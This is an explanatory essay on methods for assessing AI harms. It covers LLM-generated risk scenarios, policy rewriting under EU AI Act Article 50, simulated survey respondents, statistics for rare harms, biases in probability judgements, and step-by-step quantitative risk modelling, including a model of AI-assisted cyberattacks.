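- **AI toy:** A child tells only the toy about abuse, so no adult finds out. Children grieve when the manufacturer discontinues a toy they love. Discarded toys add to electronic waste.
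- **Griefbot:** Families leave funeral arrangements to the bot. Criminals use sensitive data about a death for blackmail. People become less able to talk about death with one another.
- **Death app:** A grey market in drugs develops. Local governments use the app to put pressure on vulnerable groups. Assisted dying becomes an industry outside healthcare, where oversight is weaker.

Two of the 19 are closer to comments on the exercise. One is that griefbots are too flexible for anyone to foresee their effects. The other is that debates about systemic risk overlook people's everyday experience of dying. The rest include some of the most useful items in the study. A toy company can act on the risk that a child will disclose abuse only to the toy, for example by deciding in advance whom the toy should alert, but it can do much less about an agent's warning that "critical thinking skills decline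 systemically among youth".

### Does the study support "agents for breadth, experts for judgement"?

Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should supply breadth and experts should supply judgement. The evidence for breadth is weaker than it looks, largely because the team built the procedure to produce systemic risks. In the last round, they gave the agents the definition of a systemic consequence and asked for several per chain. Raters judged the results against essentially the same definition, so a high score shows that GPT-4.1 mini can follow instructions. The team also excluded raters who did not call a sample risk systemic, which removed some of the people most likely to apply the term strictly.

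The agents also had to state every consequence as a present certainty. This explains some of the sweeping language, and it may have influenced the ratings, since a harm that affects "society" sounds more severe than one that affects a child in Leeds. Raters saw a sentence or two and judged how serious and likely it sounded. The question about likelihood gave no time period, and nobody compared any rating with later events. (How well models estimate probabilities themselves comes up later.)

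In most comparisons, the agents covered a wider range of topics than people did. The team sorted the risks into political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal categories and calculated how evenly they were spread, with 1 being perfectly even. For the griefbot, the agents scored 0.71, unaided laypeople 0.24 and unaided experts 0.20. But for the toy, laypeople scored 0.50 and the agents 0.42, because 78% of the agents' risks were social.

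None of the agents' 110 risks was environmental, and running the procedure more often would probably not have helped, because the distribution of topics was nearly identical from run to run. New risks became scarce after about 20 runs, but thirty runs of one model are not as independent as thirty people, so this only shows that the model would produce few other risks under these instructions. The team also tried Llama 3.3 and the larger GPT-5, and environmental effects were almost absent from those models' output too.

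An earlier experiment in *Simulating Policy Impacts* found the same narrowness. The researchers asked GPT-4 for ten stories on each of the ten themes from the European news study. Nine of the ten stories about well-being involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. Most of the stories about education had students learning about fake news. Discrimination and copyright, which human writers had raised, never appeared. Ten stories per theme is a small sample and today's models are far more capable, but an assessor should still check what a model leaves out.

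The study did not test judgement. Experts accepted nearly all of the agents' risks as systemic, the specialists disagreed with one another, and there was no record of events to show who was right. The specialists' demonstrated contribution was to widen the range of risks by adding new ones.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could rewrite all the risks in the same style, mix them and show them to one panel. Checking the lists against reality is harder. For a product already in use, researchers could look up which harms have occurred, but the model's training data may include reports of those harms, so researchers would have to use harms first reported after that data ends.

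Until someone does this, models are best used to find gaps in a list that people have already written. Fröhling and colleagues warn that AI suggestions can narrow human brainstorming, so people should write their own list before seeing the model's. The assessor can then ask the model directly about neglected topics, such as the environment, and have specialists discard generic answers.

### Rewriting a story as if a law were in force

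*Simulating Policy Impacts* introduced the second use of models, policy rewriting, to estimate how a law might change the harms that people had described in the news study. The researchers chose Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks and publishers to disclose some AI-written text and deepfakes.

Because prompting by theme gave narrow results, the researchers prompted GPT-4 separately for each of the 50 effects in the news study. For each effect, it wrote three stories of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029. They then gave it the text of Article 50 and told it to rewrite each story with the law in force. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories depicted the intended effect. GPT-4 succeeded for 39 of the 50 effects, which left 117 pairs of original and rewritten stories. It failed to depict discrimination, for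 instance, possibly because its safety training led it to avoid the subject.

The researchers recruited 234 American residents through Prolific, and six of them read each pair. Half saw the original first, and half saw the rewritten version first. They rated both versions on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Original | Rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3.66 | 3.27 | −0.38 |
| Magnitude (how many people it could affect) | 3.79 | 3.56 | −0.23 |
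| Specificity to vulnerable groups | 3.06 | 2.93 | −0.13 |
| Plausibility | 3.94 | 3.90 | −0.03 |

Severity fell for 40% of the scenarios. The size of the change depended on the theme:

| Theme | Change in severity |
|---|---|
| Legal rights (only copyright) | −0.89 |
| Autonomy | −0.72 |
| Labour | −0.63 |
| Politics | −0.56 |
| Well-being | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.36 |
| Media quality | −0.34 |
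| Security | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Social cohesion | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Education | −0.05 (not significant) |

The figure for legal rights comes from just three stories, so its top ranking means little. One effect, media fatigue, became slightly more severe after the rewriting. That change could easily be due to chance, but it makes sense because labels give readers one more thing to think about.

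### Why a milder story does not show that a policy works

When GPT-4 rewrites a story to include the law, it also makes up the law's effects. One original story describes Mary, a reader trapped in partisan news. In the new version, she notices the "AI-generated" labels, becomes suspicious and looks for articles by humans with opposing views. Her story's average severity fell from 4.67 to 2.67. A legislator needs to know whether real readers would behave like Mary, but the story assumes that they would.

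The results for labour have a similar problem. Labelling an article as machine-written doesn't stop a publisher from dismissing reporters. It can save jobs only if enough readers prefer human journalism and act on that preference. A story can include such readers even if too few exist, and it can leave out publishers who ignore the law. Human participants in the news study, when asked about a disclosure duty, objected that publishers might ignore it.

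The model can also misunderstand the law. In one rewritten story, Emily, a journalism graduate, trusts articles labelled "AI-generated" because she believes humans have reviewed them. Article 50 implies almost the opposite, because a publisher does not have to disclose AI-written text if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A rater who had not read the law would not notice the error, and the story would still count as evidence about Article 50.

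Some of the change may have nothing to do with the law. The researchers found no effect of reading order, but they did not test whether a second version is milder because GPT-4 wrote it as a revision. They could have tested this by also having GPT-4 rewrite the stories under an irrelevant law, such as one on lawnmower noise, and having people rate the results. Only a drop in severity beyond that seen with the irrelevant law could be due to Article 50. The instructions may also have made the effect smaller, since they told GPT-4 not to resolve the harm.

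The researchers describe the results as perceptions and recommend the method for exploring options before expensive trials. It can serve that purpose if assessors look for the assumptions in the stories. An assessor would learn from Mary's story that the label works only if readers notice it, distrust the article and look elsewhere. Assessors can test each of these steps in an experiment with real readers, but they would not see the steps in a ranking of policies by average drop in severity.

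### Simulated respondents

In silicon sampling, researchers give a model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old conservative woman from Ohio, and have it answer a survey as she would. They repeat this with many descriptions to create an artificial population.

Some results are encouraging. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American respondents and obtained correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and real answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, across 57 surveys about personal-care products, simulated answers reproduced people's ranking of the products about 90% as well as people reproduce their own. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a study that reached 85% on a similar measure, but it gave its models two-hour interviews with the people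 they imitated, and an assessor who had conducted those interviews could have asked the survey questions directly.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared two Claude and two Llama models with a much simpler method, a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic characteristics. The comparison used 10 questions about American attitudes and 16 about values in 63 countries.

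None of the models beat the table at predicting individual answers. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model essentially tied with it. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right between 17.0% and 24.9% of the time when they had to give a single answer. The models were much better at reproducing the overall distribution of answers, especially when asked for percentages.

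The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. As a result, a team that used the models to find out which group held a view most strongly would have picked the wrong group at least half the time. Larger models did no better. An assessor who used simulated respondents to find out which group most fears a tool could easily protect the wrong people.

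In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) examined whether the simulated population contains the same kinds of people as the real one. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated person and to the nearest other real person. Their score is the 95th percentile of the first distance divided by the 95th percentile of the second. They used the 95th percentile to focus on people who are hard to match. A score of 1 means that the simulation covers real people as well as another human sample would.

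| Method | World Values Survey (US sample) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Drawing each answer separately from the human totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also keeps links between pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Drawing each answer separately can produce contradictory profiles, such as a devout atheist, yet in the main tests this method covered real people better than any of the language models. More capable models and longer reasoning closed this gap in some cases, but no language model beat the statistical model. Separate drawing and the statistical model had an advantage because they used the human answers that a simulation is supposed to replace. The comparison still shows that simulated samples leave out many real people. This matters in a search for harms because a person with an unusual combination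 of views or circumstances may be the only one to raise a particular danger.

*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites evidence that simulated respondents perform worst on socially sensitive topics, where their answers shift towards what is socially desirable. They are therefore a poor way to estimate, for example, how many employees secretly paste confidential files into a chatbot.

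Checks on simulated answers are not always strict. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews a study that simulated surveys and interviews with software contributors. The researchers in that study compared the simulated ratings with human ones, but they judged the written explanations only on whether they seemed believable, and language models are good at producing believable text. The Pew Research Center ran its own test in September 2026, which *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cites under the title "Can AI stand in for human survey-takers? Not really".

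A simulated panel can still help an assessor test a draft questionnaire. The assessor can run the draft through a model and rewrite any questions that produce confused or identical answers. The assessor should then discard the simulated answers and test the new wording on a few people, since a question that a model answers clearly may confuse a human respondent.

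## Why rare and severe harms are hard to estimate from stories and surveys

After an assessor collects stories and survey answers, someone has to decide which harms deserve money and attention. A common measure is expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause.

Suppose 10 million people use an AI program that manages their payments. Each year it makes a £20 mistake for one user in 100, which costs users £2 million in total. It also has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of setting off a failure across the banking system that would cost £100 billion. The expected cost of that failure is £10 million a year, five times the cost of the everyday mistakes, but most users will never see it happen.

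This ranking depends on a probability that nobody has measured. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm of the failure falls to £1 million and the everyday mistakes matter more. The company can count the everyday mistakes from its refunds and complaints, but it has no such records for estimating the chance of a failure that hasn't happened yet.

The largest harms can outweigh everything else even when their probability is small. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) considers disasters that would wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. He thinks it misguided to put their combined probability below 25%, but argues that even about 1% would merit very serious attention because so much is at stake. He adds that trial and error is futile with such disasters, so an assessor cannot wait to learn from the first case.

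### What it means when no user reports a harm

If a survey of 1,000 users turns up no case of a harm, the harm may still be fairly common. Suppose each user has the same chance *p* of suffering the harm and reporting it. The chance that *n* independent users all report nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same expression that gave the chance of every writer leaving out an effect. To find the highest rate that fits the silence reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

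(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one sample in 20 would contain no reports of the harm, so 3/*n* is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out a disaster rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30, drawing on a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

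If none of 1,000 users reports the harm, the limit is 0.3%, which can still be many people if the tool is popular. The table shows the limit for different sample sizes, assuming nobody in the sample reports the harm. Two of the sizes come from surveys by Pew and Anthropic.

| Users questioned | Highest rate compatible with silence | Possible victims among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
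| 5,410 (Pew's public sample) | 0.055% | 55,000 |
| 80,508 (Anthropic's interviews) | 0.0037% | 3,700 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

To show that a harm affects fewer than one user in a million, an assessor would therefore need to survey about 3 million users and receive no reports of it. The assessor would need the same number for a 95% chance of hearing from at least one victim of a one-in-a-million harm, and surveys of the kind described so far are all far smaller.

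These figures also hold only if users notice the harm and report it. If users report only one case in ten, and none of 1,000 users reports the harm, the upper limit on its rate is 3% rather than 0.3%. The most severe harms may not be reported at all, because someone who died after following a chatbot's medical advice cannot answer a survey.

The upper limit is easy to misuse as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can mislead when analysts use them in later calculations, and recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative". Suppose a regulator compares two equally safe tools, one with 1,000 users and the other with 100,000, and no user of either has reported harm. If the regulator treats the upper limits as the real rates, the first tool looks a hundred times more dangerous only because it has had less testing. The article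 recommends starting from whatever else is known about the risk, such as the record of similar products, and working with the whole range of uncertainty. That is good advice for a new version of an old tool, but for a harm without precedent, the only prior information may be somebody's judgement, which has its own problems.

### When one event would hit everybody

The rule of three fails for a harm that would strike all users at once. The textbook *Statistics for Business*, in O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, limits the rule to independent events with a constant probability. When each user runs a separate risk of receiving a wrong answer, the events are nearly independent. But if a faulty update could shut down the same AI service in every hospital on the same night, the users share one risk. Before a shutdown happens, no user has one to report, so surveying a million users gives no more information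 about its probability than surveying ten.

Many harms fall between these extremes. If a tool tends to fail for a whole hospital at a time, 1,000 nurses in ten hospitals who report no failures count as roughly ten observations. With so few, the exact formula 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) is more accurate than 3/*n*. It gives an upper limit of 26% of hospitals, whereas counting each nurse as a separate observation would give 0.3% of nurses.

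For a failure that would affect everyone, the closest substitute for a sample of users is a sample of years. Five years without a disaster are compatible with an annual chance of disaster as high as 45%. Even this limit assumes that the chance stays constant, but it will change if more hospitals come to depend on the model or the company replaces it every few months.

Bostrom raises a further problem for disasters that would leave nobody to observe them. Even if life dies out on the vast majority of Earth-like planets before intelligence evolves, any people who exist will be on a planet where it didn't. Their long survival therefore gives them no reason to expect that they will continue to survive. Bostrom describes the study of such selection effects as methodologically very complex. The argument applies only to events that would have removed the observers. People survive banking crises,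 so a century without one is evidence, though weak, about how likely one is.

### Why detail makes a story convincing but less probable

Since records say so little about rare events, people have to judge how likely they are, and a story is a poor basis for that judgement. Take two statements about 2029:

- A European country has a run on its banks.
- A chatbot invents a rumour about a bank, the rumour spreads, and a European country has a run on its banks.

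Every future in which the second statement is true is also one in which the first is true, but banks can also collapse without any help from a chatbot. The second statement therefore cannot be more probable. In symbols, if A is the bank run and B the chatbot's rumour,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A),

because P(B given A) is at most 1. Each further step multiplies the total by another number no greater than 1. A plot with five steps, each 80% likely once the previous one has happened, has only a 33% chance of happening in full.

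People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their best-known problem describes Linda, a 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

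Their experiments on forecasts matter more for scenario writing. In 1982 they asked 245 students and 115 participants in an international forecasting congress about possible events in 1983. Most of the congress participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of an outcome alone, and another estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The percentages are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the effect of a few very high answers.

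| Judges | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries break off relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

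Adding an invasion to a scenario about a diplomatic break more than tripled the probability people gave it, although requiring both events could only lower the true probability.

Some answers about Linda may arise because people take a short statement to exclude what a longer one adds, so that "bank teller" means "bank teller but not a feminist". But when Tversky and Kahneman changed the short statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the longer one higher. This reading also does little to explain the forecasts. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group there saw only one version, so people who judged the short one had no mention of an invasion to rule out. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that forecasters given the longer version considered how likely a break would be *if* Russia invaded, and that this higher figure raised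 their estimates.

The error depends on a causal link as well as on added detail. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man chosen from a health survey, 58% of students rated "he is over 55 and has had a heart attack" as more probable than "he has had a heart attack". The figure fell to 29% when the age described a second, unrelated man. Adding a motive has a similar effect. Only 23% of students ranked the possibility that a convicted smuggler had killed an employee above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% of students who read that he might have killed the employee to prevent a conversation with the police.

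Scenario-writing tasks call for motives and causal links, and they reward believable stories. These instructions help an assessor understand how a harm could happen, but readers tend to overestimate how probable the resulting stories are. A panel's average plausibility rating therefore partly measures the quality of the writing.

Knowing the subject does not stop people from judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. Physicians made this error 91% of the time when they ranked how likely a described patient was to have various symptoms. Training in statistics helped when the comparison was obvious: in one version of the Linda problem, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. But Tversky and Kahneman chose their problems to provoke errors, and they caution that the results do not show how common such errors are elsewhere.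 An assessor can conclude that a detailed story is likely to mislead, but cannot tell from these results how much to adjust a rating.

People make fewer errors in judging combined events when asked for counts instead of percentages. When students were asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% wrongly gave the combination the higher figure. When asked how many out of 100 men, only 25% did. Asking first for the number of men over 55 cut the error rate to 11%. Critics attribute part of the improvement to clearer wording, but an assessor benefits either way. Instead of asking how likely a story is, a survey could ask in how many of 1,000 towns using a tool the local newspaper would publish a dangerous error, and in how many of those an editor had failed to read the article. This wording is much less natural for an event that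 can happen only once to the whole world.

### Imagining an event makes it seem more likely

A story can also distort the judgement of the person who writes it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll had students imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). According to Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), students who had imagined Ford winning thought a Ford victory more likely than those who had imagined Carter winning did, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll's explanation is that an event seems more likely once it is easier to picture.

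The finding has support beyond one election. De Brigard and colleagues' *Coming to Grips With the Past* cites three further studies from the 1980s in which repeatedly imagining a future event made people think it more likely. Koriat and colleagues report that merely naming an outcome can raise its judged probability, and that the effect is particularly strong when people first imagine or explain the outcome. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to the claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

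An assessor should therefore not ask participants for a probability straight after they have written a story about the event. Asking beforehand is better, although the question itself still names the outcome. A comparison group that writes about something else and then answers the same question would show how much the writing raised the estimate. The researchers' own estimates need checking too, because people who code a hundred stories about disaster spend much longer imagining it than any participant. The size of the effect is less clear for very rare harms, because Ford had a realistic chance of winning, and a modest shift in a judgement near 50% is weak evidence of how far a judgement near one in a million would move.

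The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran scenario exercises with political forecasters and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that, after working through many possible futures, they tended to give too much probability to too many of them. As a result, the probabilities of outcomes that could not occur together added up to more than 100%. The open-minded forecasters, whose predictions were generally better, were especially susceptible. If a group considers three incompatible futures for a hospital's AI system and gives each a 45% chance, at least one of those estimates must be too high, because they add up to 135%. A group that writes only one scenario can't check its estimate this way.

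### Dull routes to disaster

Estimates can also go wrong because some harms would make bad stories and so never become stories at all. Bostrom calls this good-story bias. If people learn what is "realistic" from films and novels, they will overrate entertaining futures. He notes that films often show heroes fighting off robots or monsters but hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, which may be much more probable. He recommends giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones, and thinks this may raise the overall estimate of risk.

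Bostrom presents this bias as a supposition about intuition and does not measure it, but it could easily affect scenario-writing tasks. For example, a program that summarises patients' letters might regularly leave out one rare allergy. Patients would die one at a time in different hospitals, and no doctor would see more than one case. This harm has no villain or turning point, and the patients would never find out what had happened. A participant who has 300 words and hopes to earn a bonus will probably write about a hacker instead. The need for a plot probably also explains why protests were so common in the European news stories.

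Many unremarkable failures can also be more likely, taken together, than one dramatic failure. Suppose a dramatic plot has five steps, each 60% likely given the one before, so the whole plot has a probability of about 8%. Suppose the same system can also fail in 100 independent, unremarkable ways, each with a probability of 0.1%. The chance that at least one of them occurs is about 9.5%, though each would seem hardly worth reporting on its own. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour a single chain of likely steps over an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways.

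Professional planners have the same difficulty, and planning around a skewed set of scenarios can make other harms more likely. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) examines the use of fictional scenarios about AI in national security. It cites Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Kanwisher argues that planning for it increased the risk of other disasters, because weapons on hair-trigger alert are easier to launch by accident.

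Montgomery and Nelson advise writers to keep to a "minimal rewrite of the future" and to avoid heroic assumptions about technology. This rule would remove some fantasies, but it is risky in a field that changes quickly. A writer who followed it in November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, might well have left out the chatbots that participants in the two scenario studies wrote about in 2023. A more direct remedy is to ask every participant, after the story, for the most boring way the tool could do serious damage.

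### How the answer format changes the estimate

If an assessor asks people for the probability of a rare event instead of using stories, their answers can depend more on the form of the question than on what they believe.

The clearest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American research group. In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For comparison, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. A discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the following median estimates, in percentages, from FRI's report.

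| Event by 2100 | Public | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 0.38% | 3% |

In a follow-up survey, FRI returned to the same members of the public with a different format. It first showed them ten events with their probabilities, including these:

- "1 in 2": a coin lands on tails;
- "1 in 300,000": a person dies from lightning at some point in life;
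- "1 in 10,000,000": a random newborn becomes president of the United States.

Participants then filled in the X in "1-in-X" for each risk. The median for human extinction was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

This difference matters greatly for a decision based on expected harm. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to fewer than 270. A government that trusted the first estimate would treat AI as an emergency, but if it trusted the second, it might give AI a lower priority than household accidents.

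FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, discussed the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thinks people who name a low percentage often do not distinguish 2% from 1 in 300,000. For example, he recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about human extinction from AI and, in his paraphrase, put the chance at about 15%.

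The lower numbers are not necessarily more accurate. When FRI removed the least likely events from its examples, several participants chose the lowest number that remained. They may have badly misjudged the risk or, as Karger suggests, may only have meant that it was very low. FRI also changed both the form of the answer and the examples at once, so the effect of each cannot be determined from the comparison. A study could separate the two effects by using four groups, two answering in percentages and two in "1 in X" form, with only one group of each pair seeing examples.

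As of that interview, in September 2024, FRI had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If a new format lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1,000, the result would be about 1 in 33,000.

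Part of the effect may come from how the numbers are presented. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a risk of "5%" less threatening than one of "1 in 20". Someone who wants to express the same mild worry in both formats may therefore pick a smaller probability when answering in the "1 in X" format. But this could hardly account for a factor of 600,000, so the examples, or the low numbers they brought to mind, probably explain most of the effect.

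The article recommends stating probabilities below 1% as frequencies, since percentages would need decimals, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. FRI's examples and answers both used such figures. A survey could instead always ask how many people out of 10 million a harm would affect, and show respondents the equivalent percentage before they confirm their answer.

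Ordinary survey scales are too coarse to record the probability of rare harms. On a scale of whole percentages, the smallest answer above zero is 1%, which is 10,000 times as high as one in a million. The lowest option on Tversky and Kahneman's scale was "less than .01%", so their students and forecasters could not express such a risk exactly either. Averaging the answers can also distort the estimate. If 99 respondents correctly answer "one in a million" and one misreads the question and answers 50%, the mean is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times too high. The median is unaffected by that mistake, but it would also be unaffected by a single respondent who gave a different answer because they knew something the others did not.

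Karger proposes testing question formats on events with known frequencies. Researchers can ask people how likely an American is to die from a bee sting, then compare the answers with death statistics to see which format brings people closest. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers. The method should at least identify formats that produce nonsense, but it cannot show that someone who is good at estimating bee-sting deaths is also good at estimating disasters that have never happened. For those disasters, assessors turn to expert panels and methods from insurance underwriting.

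### Harms that nobody had listed

Supporters of scenario writing can reply that scenarios are meant to reveal harms nobody had listed, not to estimate how likely harms are. An assessment cannot assign any probability to a harm that is missing from its list. Despite their warnings, Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. Montgomery and Nelson defend a similar approach, which they call possibilistic thinking, following the sociologist Lee Clarke. People using it consider how bad an event would be and what would lead to it, but not how likely it is.

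Their example of success is Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. It revealed that hospitals lacked spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would clash over decisions. Both weaknesses would also matter in a natural epidemic, so officials could address them without knowing the probability of an attack. An assessor can look for similar measures in AI scenarios. A hospital that can run for a week without its AI system is better prepared for a cyberattack, a faulty update or the supplier's bankruptcy, regardless of which is most likely.

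Scenarios avoid these problems when they are used only to list possible harms, not to estimate how likely they are. A writer can describe a failure that has never occurred, even if 3 million users have nothing to report. The answer format doesn't matter when nobody is asked for a probability, and a story that readers find too convincing does no harm if it only adds an item to the list.

Using stories only to list possible harms does not remove good-story bias, because a slow failure that makes a poor plot will still be missing from the list. The other problems also return when an organisation cannot afford to address every item. Without probabilities, it is likely to choose the most vivid ones. Montgomery and Nelson describe an extreme case, the American "one percent doctrine", under which officials treated a threat with a 1% chance of being real as a certainty. They blame it for the excessive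 vigilance over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

According to Montgomery and Nelson, the FBI and the aviation authority were warned before the September 11 attacks that somebody might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act because they thought the plot highly unlikely. The attacks are therefore a mixed example of the "failure of imagination" that investigators blamed, since somebody had imagined the plot and officials gave it too little weight. A scenario exercise would have raised the possibility again, but officials would still have needed a reason to take it seriously.

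## Putting probabilities on scenarios

An assessor can estimate a scenario's probability by splitting it into steps and estimating the probability of each one, by questioning a panel of experts in several rounds, or by asking insurance underwriters, who estimate how often losses occur and how large they are. The assessor can also combine these methods by asking the panel or the underwriters to estimate each step.

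### Splitting a scenario into steps

In one scenario, a chatbot invents a rumour about a bank. To estimate how likely such a rumour is to start a banking crisis in a given year, an assessor could split the scenario into four steps. Experts would then estimate the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones have happened. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
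|---|---|---|
| A: A popular chatbot tells many users that a sound bank is about to fail | 20% | 20% |
| B: The rumour spreads widely before the bank can refute it | 30% | 6% |
| C: Enough customers withdraw their money to bring the bank down | 10% | 0.6% |
| D: The panic spreads and other banks fail | 5% | 0.03% |

The running total comes from multiplying the estimates:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

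The result is 0.03% a year, or about 1 in 3,300.

Different people can estimate the probabilities of different steps. The chatbot's maker can test how often it invents claims about banks, and financial historians know how often one bank's failure has spread to others. Splitting the scenario into steps also helps to locate disagreements. Two experts whose overall estimates differ by a factor of ten may discover that they disagree only about how likely customers are to withdraw their money.

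However, small errors in the steps can compound into a large error in the combined probability. If all four estimates are off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about five, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.006% to 0.15%. Independent errors partly cancel out, and the result would then typically be off by a factor of only a little over two. But if one pessimist estimates all four steps, the errors will probably all be in the same direction.

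Experts can also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The 10% for step C is the chance that customers bring the bank down once a rumour is spreading. An expert who estimates the chance in an ordinary year instead might answer 0.1%, which would make the total 100 times too low.

Splitting a story into many steps can also make its estimated probability too low. If a story has ten steps and each is 99% certain, the whole story has a probability of about 90%. An expert who dislikes sounding overconfident and rates each step at 90% will arrive at about 35%. A story is therefore best split only where somebody knows something about the separate steps.

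An assessor who leaves out some routes to a harm will underestimate its total probability, even if the estimate for each listed route is right. AI could also start a banking crisis through a forged video of a bank's director, trading programs that all sell a bank's shares at once, or a faulty update that blocks payments. If each of these also has a probability of 0.03%, the chance of a crisis is about 0.12%, four times the original figure. People's tendency to overrate detailed stories biases estimates upward, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

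The assessor can roughly check the estimate by starting from how often the outcome happens for any reason. Suppose a country has a banking crisis about once every 25 years, or 4% a year. A figure of 0.03% then implies that fewer than one crisis in 100 would start with a chatbot's rumour. The assessor can ask bankers whether that sounds right, and can add a line for "all other routes" if it does not.

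### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) develops this approach into a procedure of six linked steps. The procedure is meant for the four risks that the code of practice for the EU AI Act treats as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The researchers have tested it mostly on cyberattacks, because AI is already increasing that risk and it is comparatively easy to quantify. They divide a risk into representative scenarios, build a separate model for each and split each model into the components of a risk equation. Since historical data are scarce, experts estimate the values of these components through a modified Delphi process.

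A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), splits an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics that hackers use, such as gaining access to a network or stealing data from it. The catalogue is detailed enough to cover both a beginner's simple attack and a government's complex one. The researchers chose it over mapping every way into one typical computer network because AI helps attackers by different amounts on different networks, and there are few data on any specific one. No attack has to use every tactic, so the researchers first select the tactics that matter for each scenario. If they multiplied in the probabilities of steps that an attacker could skip, the attack would look less likely to succeed than it is.

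For example, suppose an attack needs four steps and an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each one. The attack succeeds about 0.8% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 40%, the attack succeeds about 2.6% of the time, so modest help at every step more than triples the success rate. A survey that asked only whether AI is "somewhat useful" to hackers would not measure this increase.

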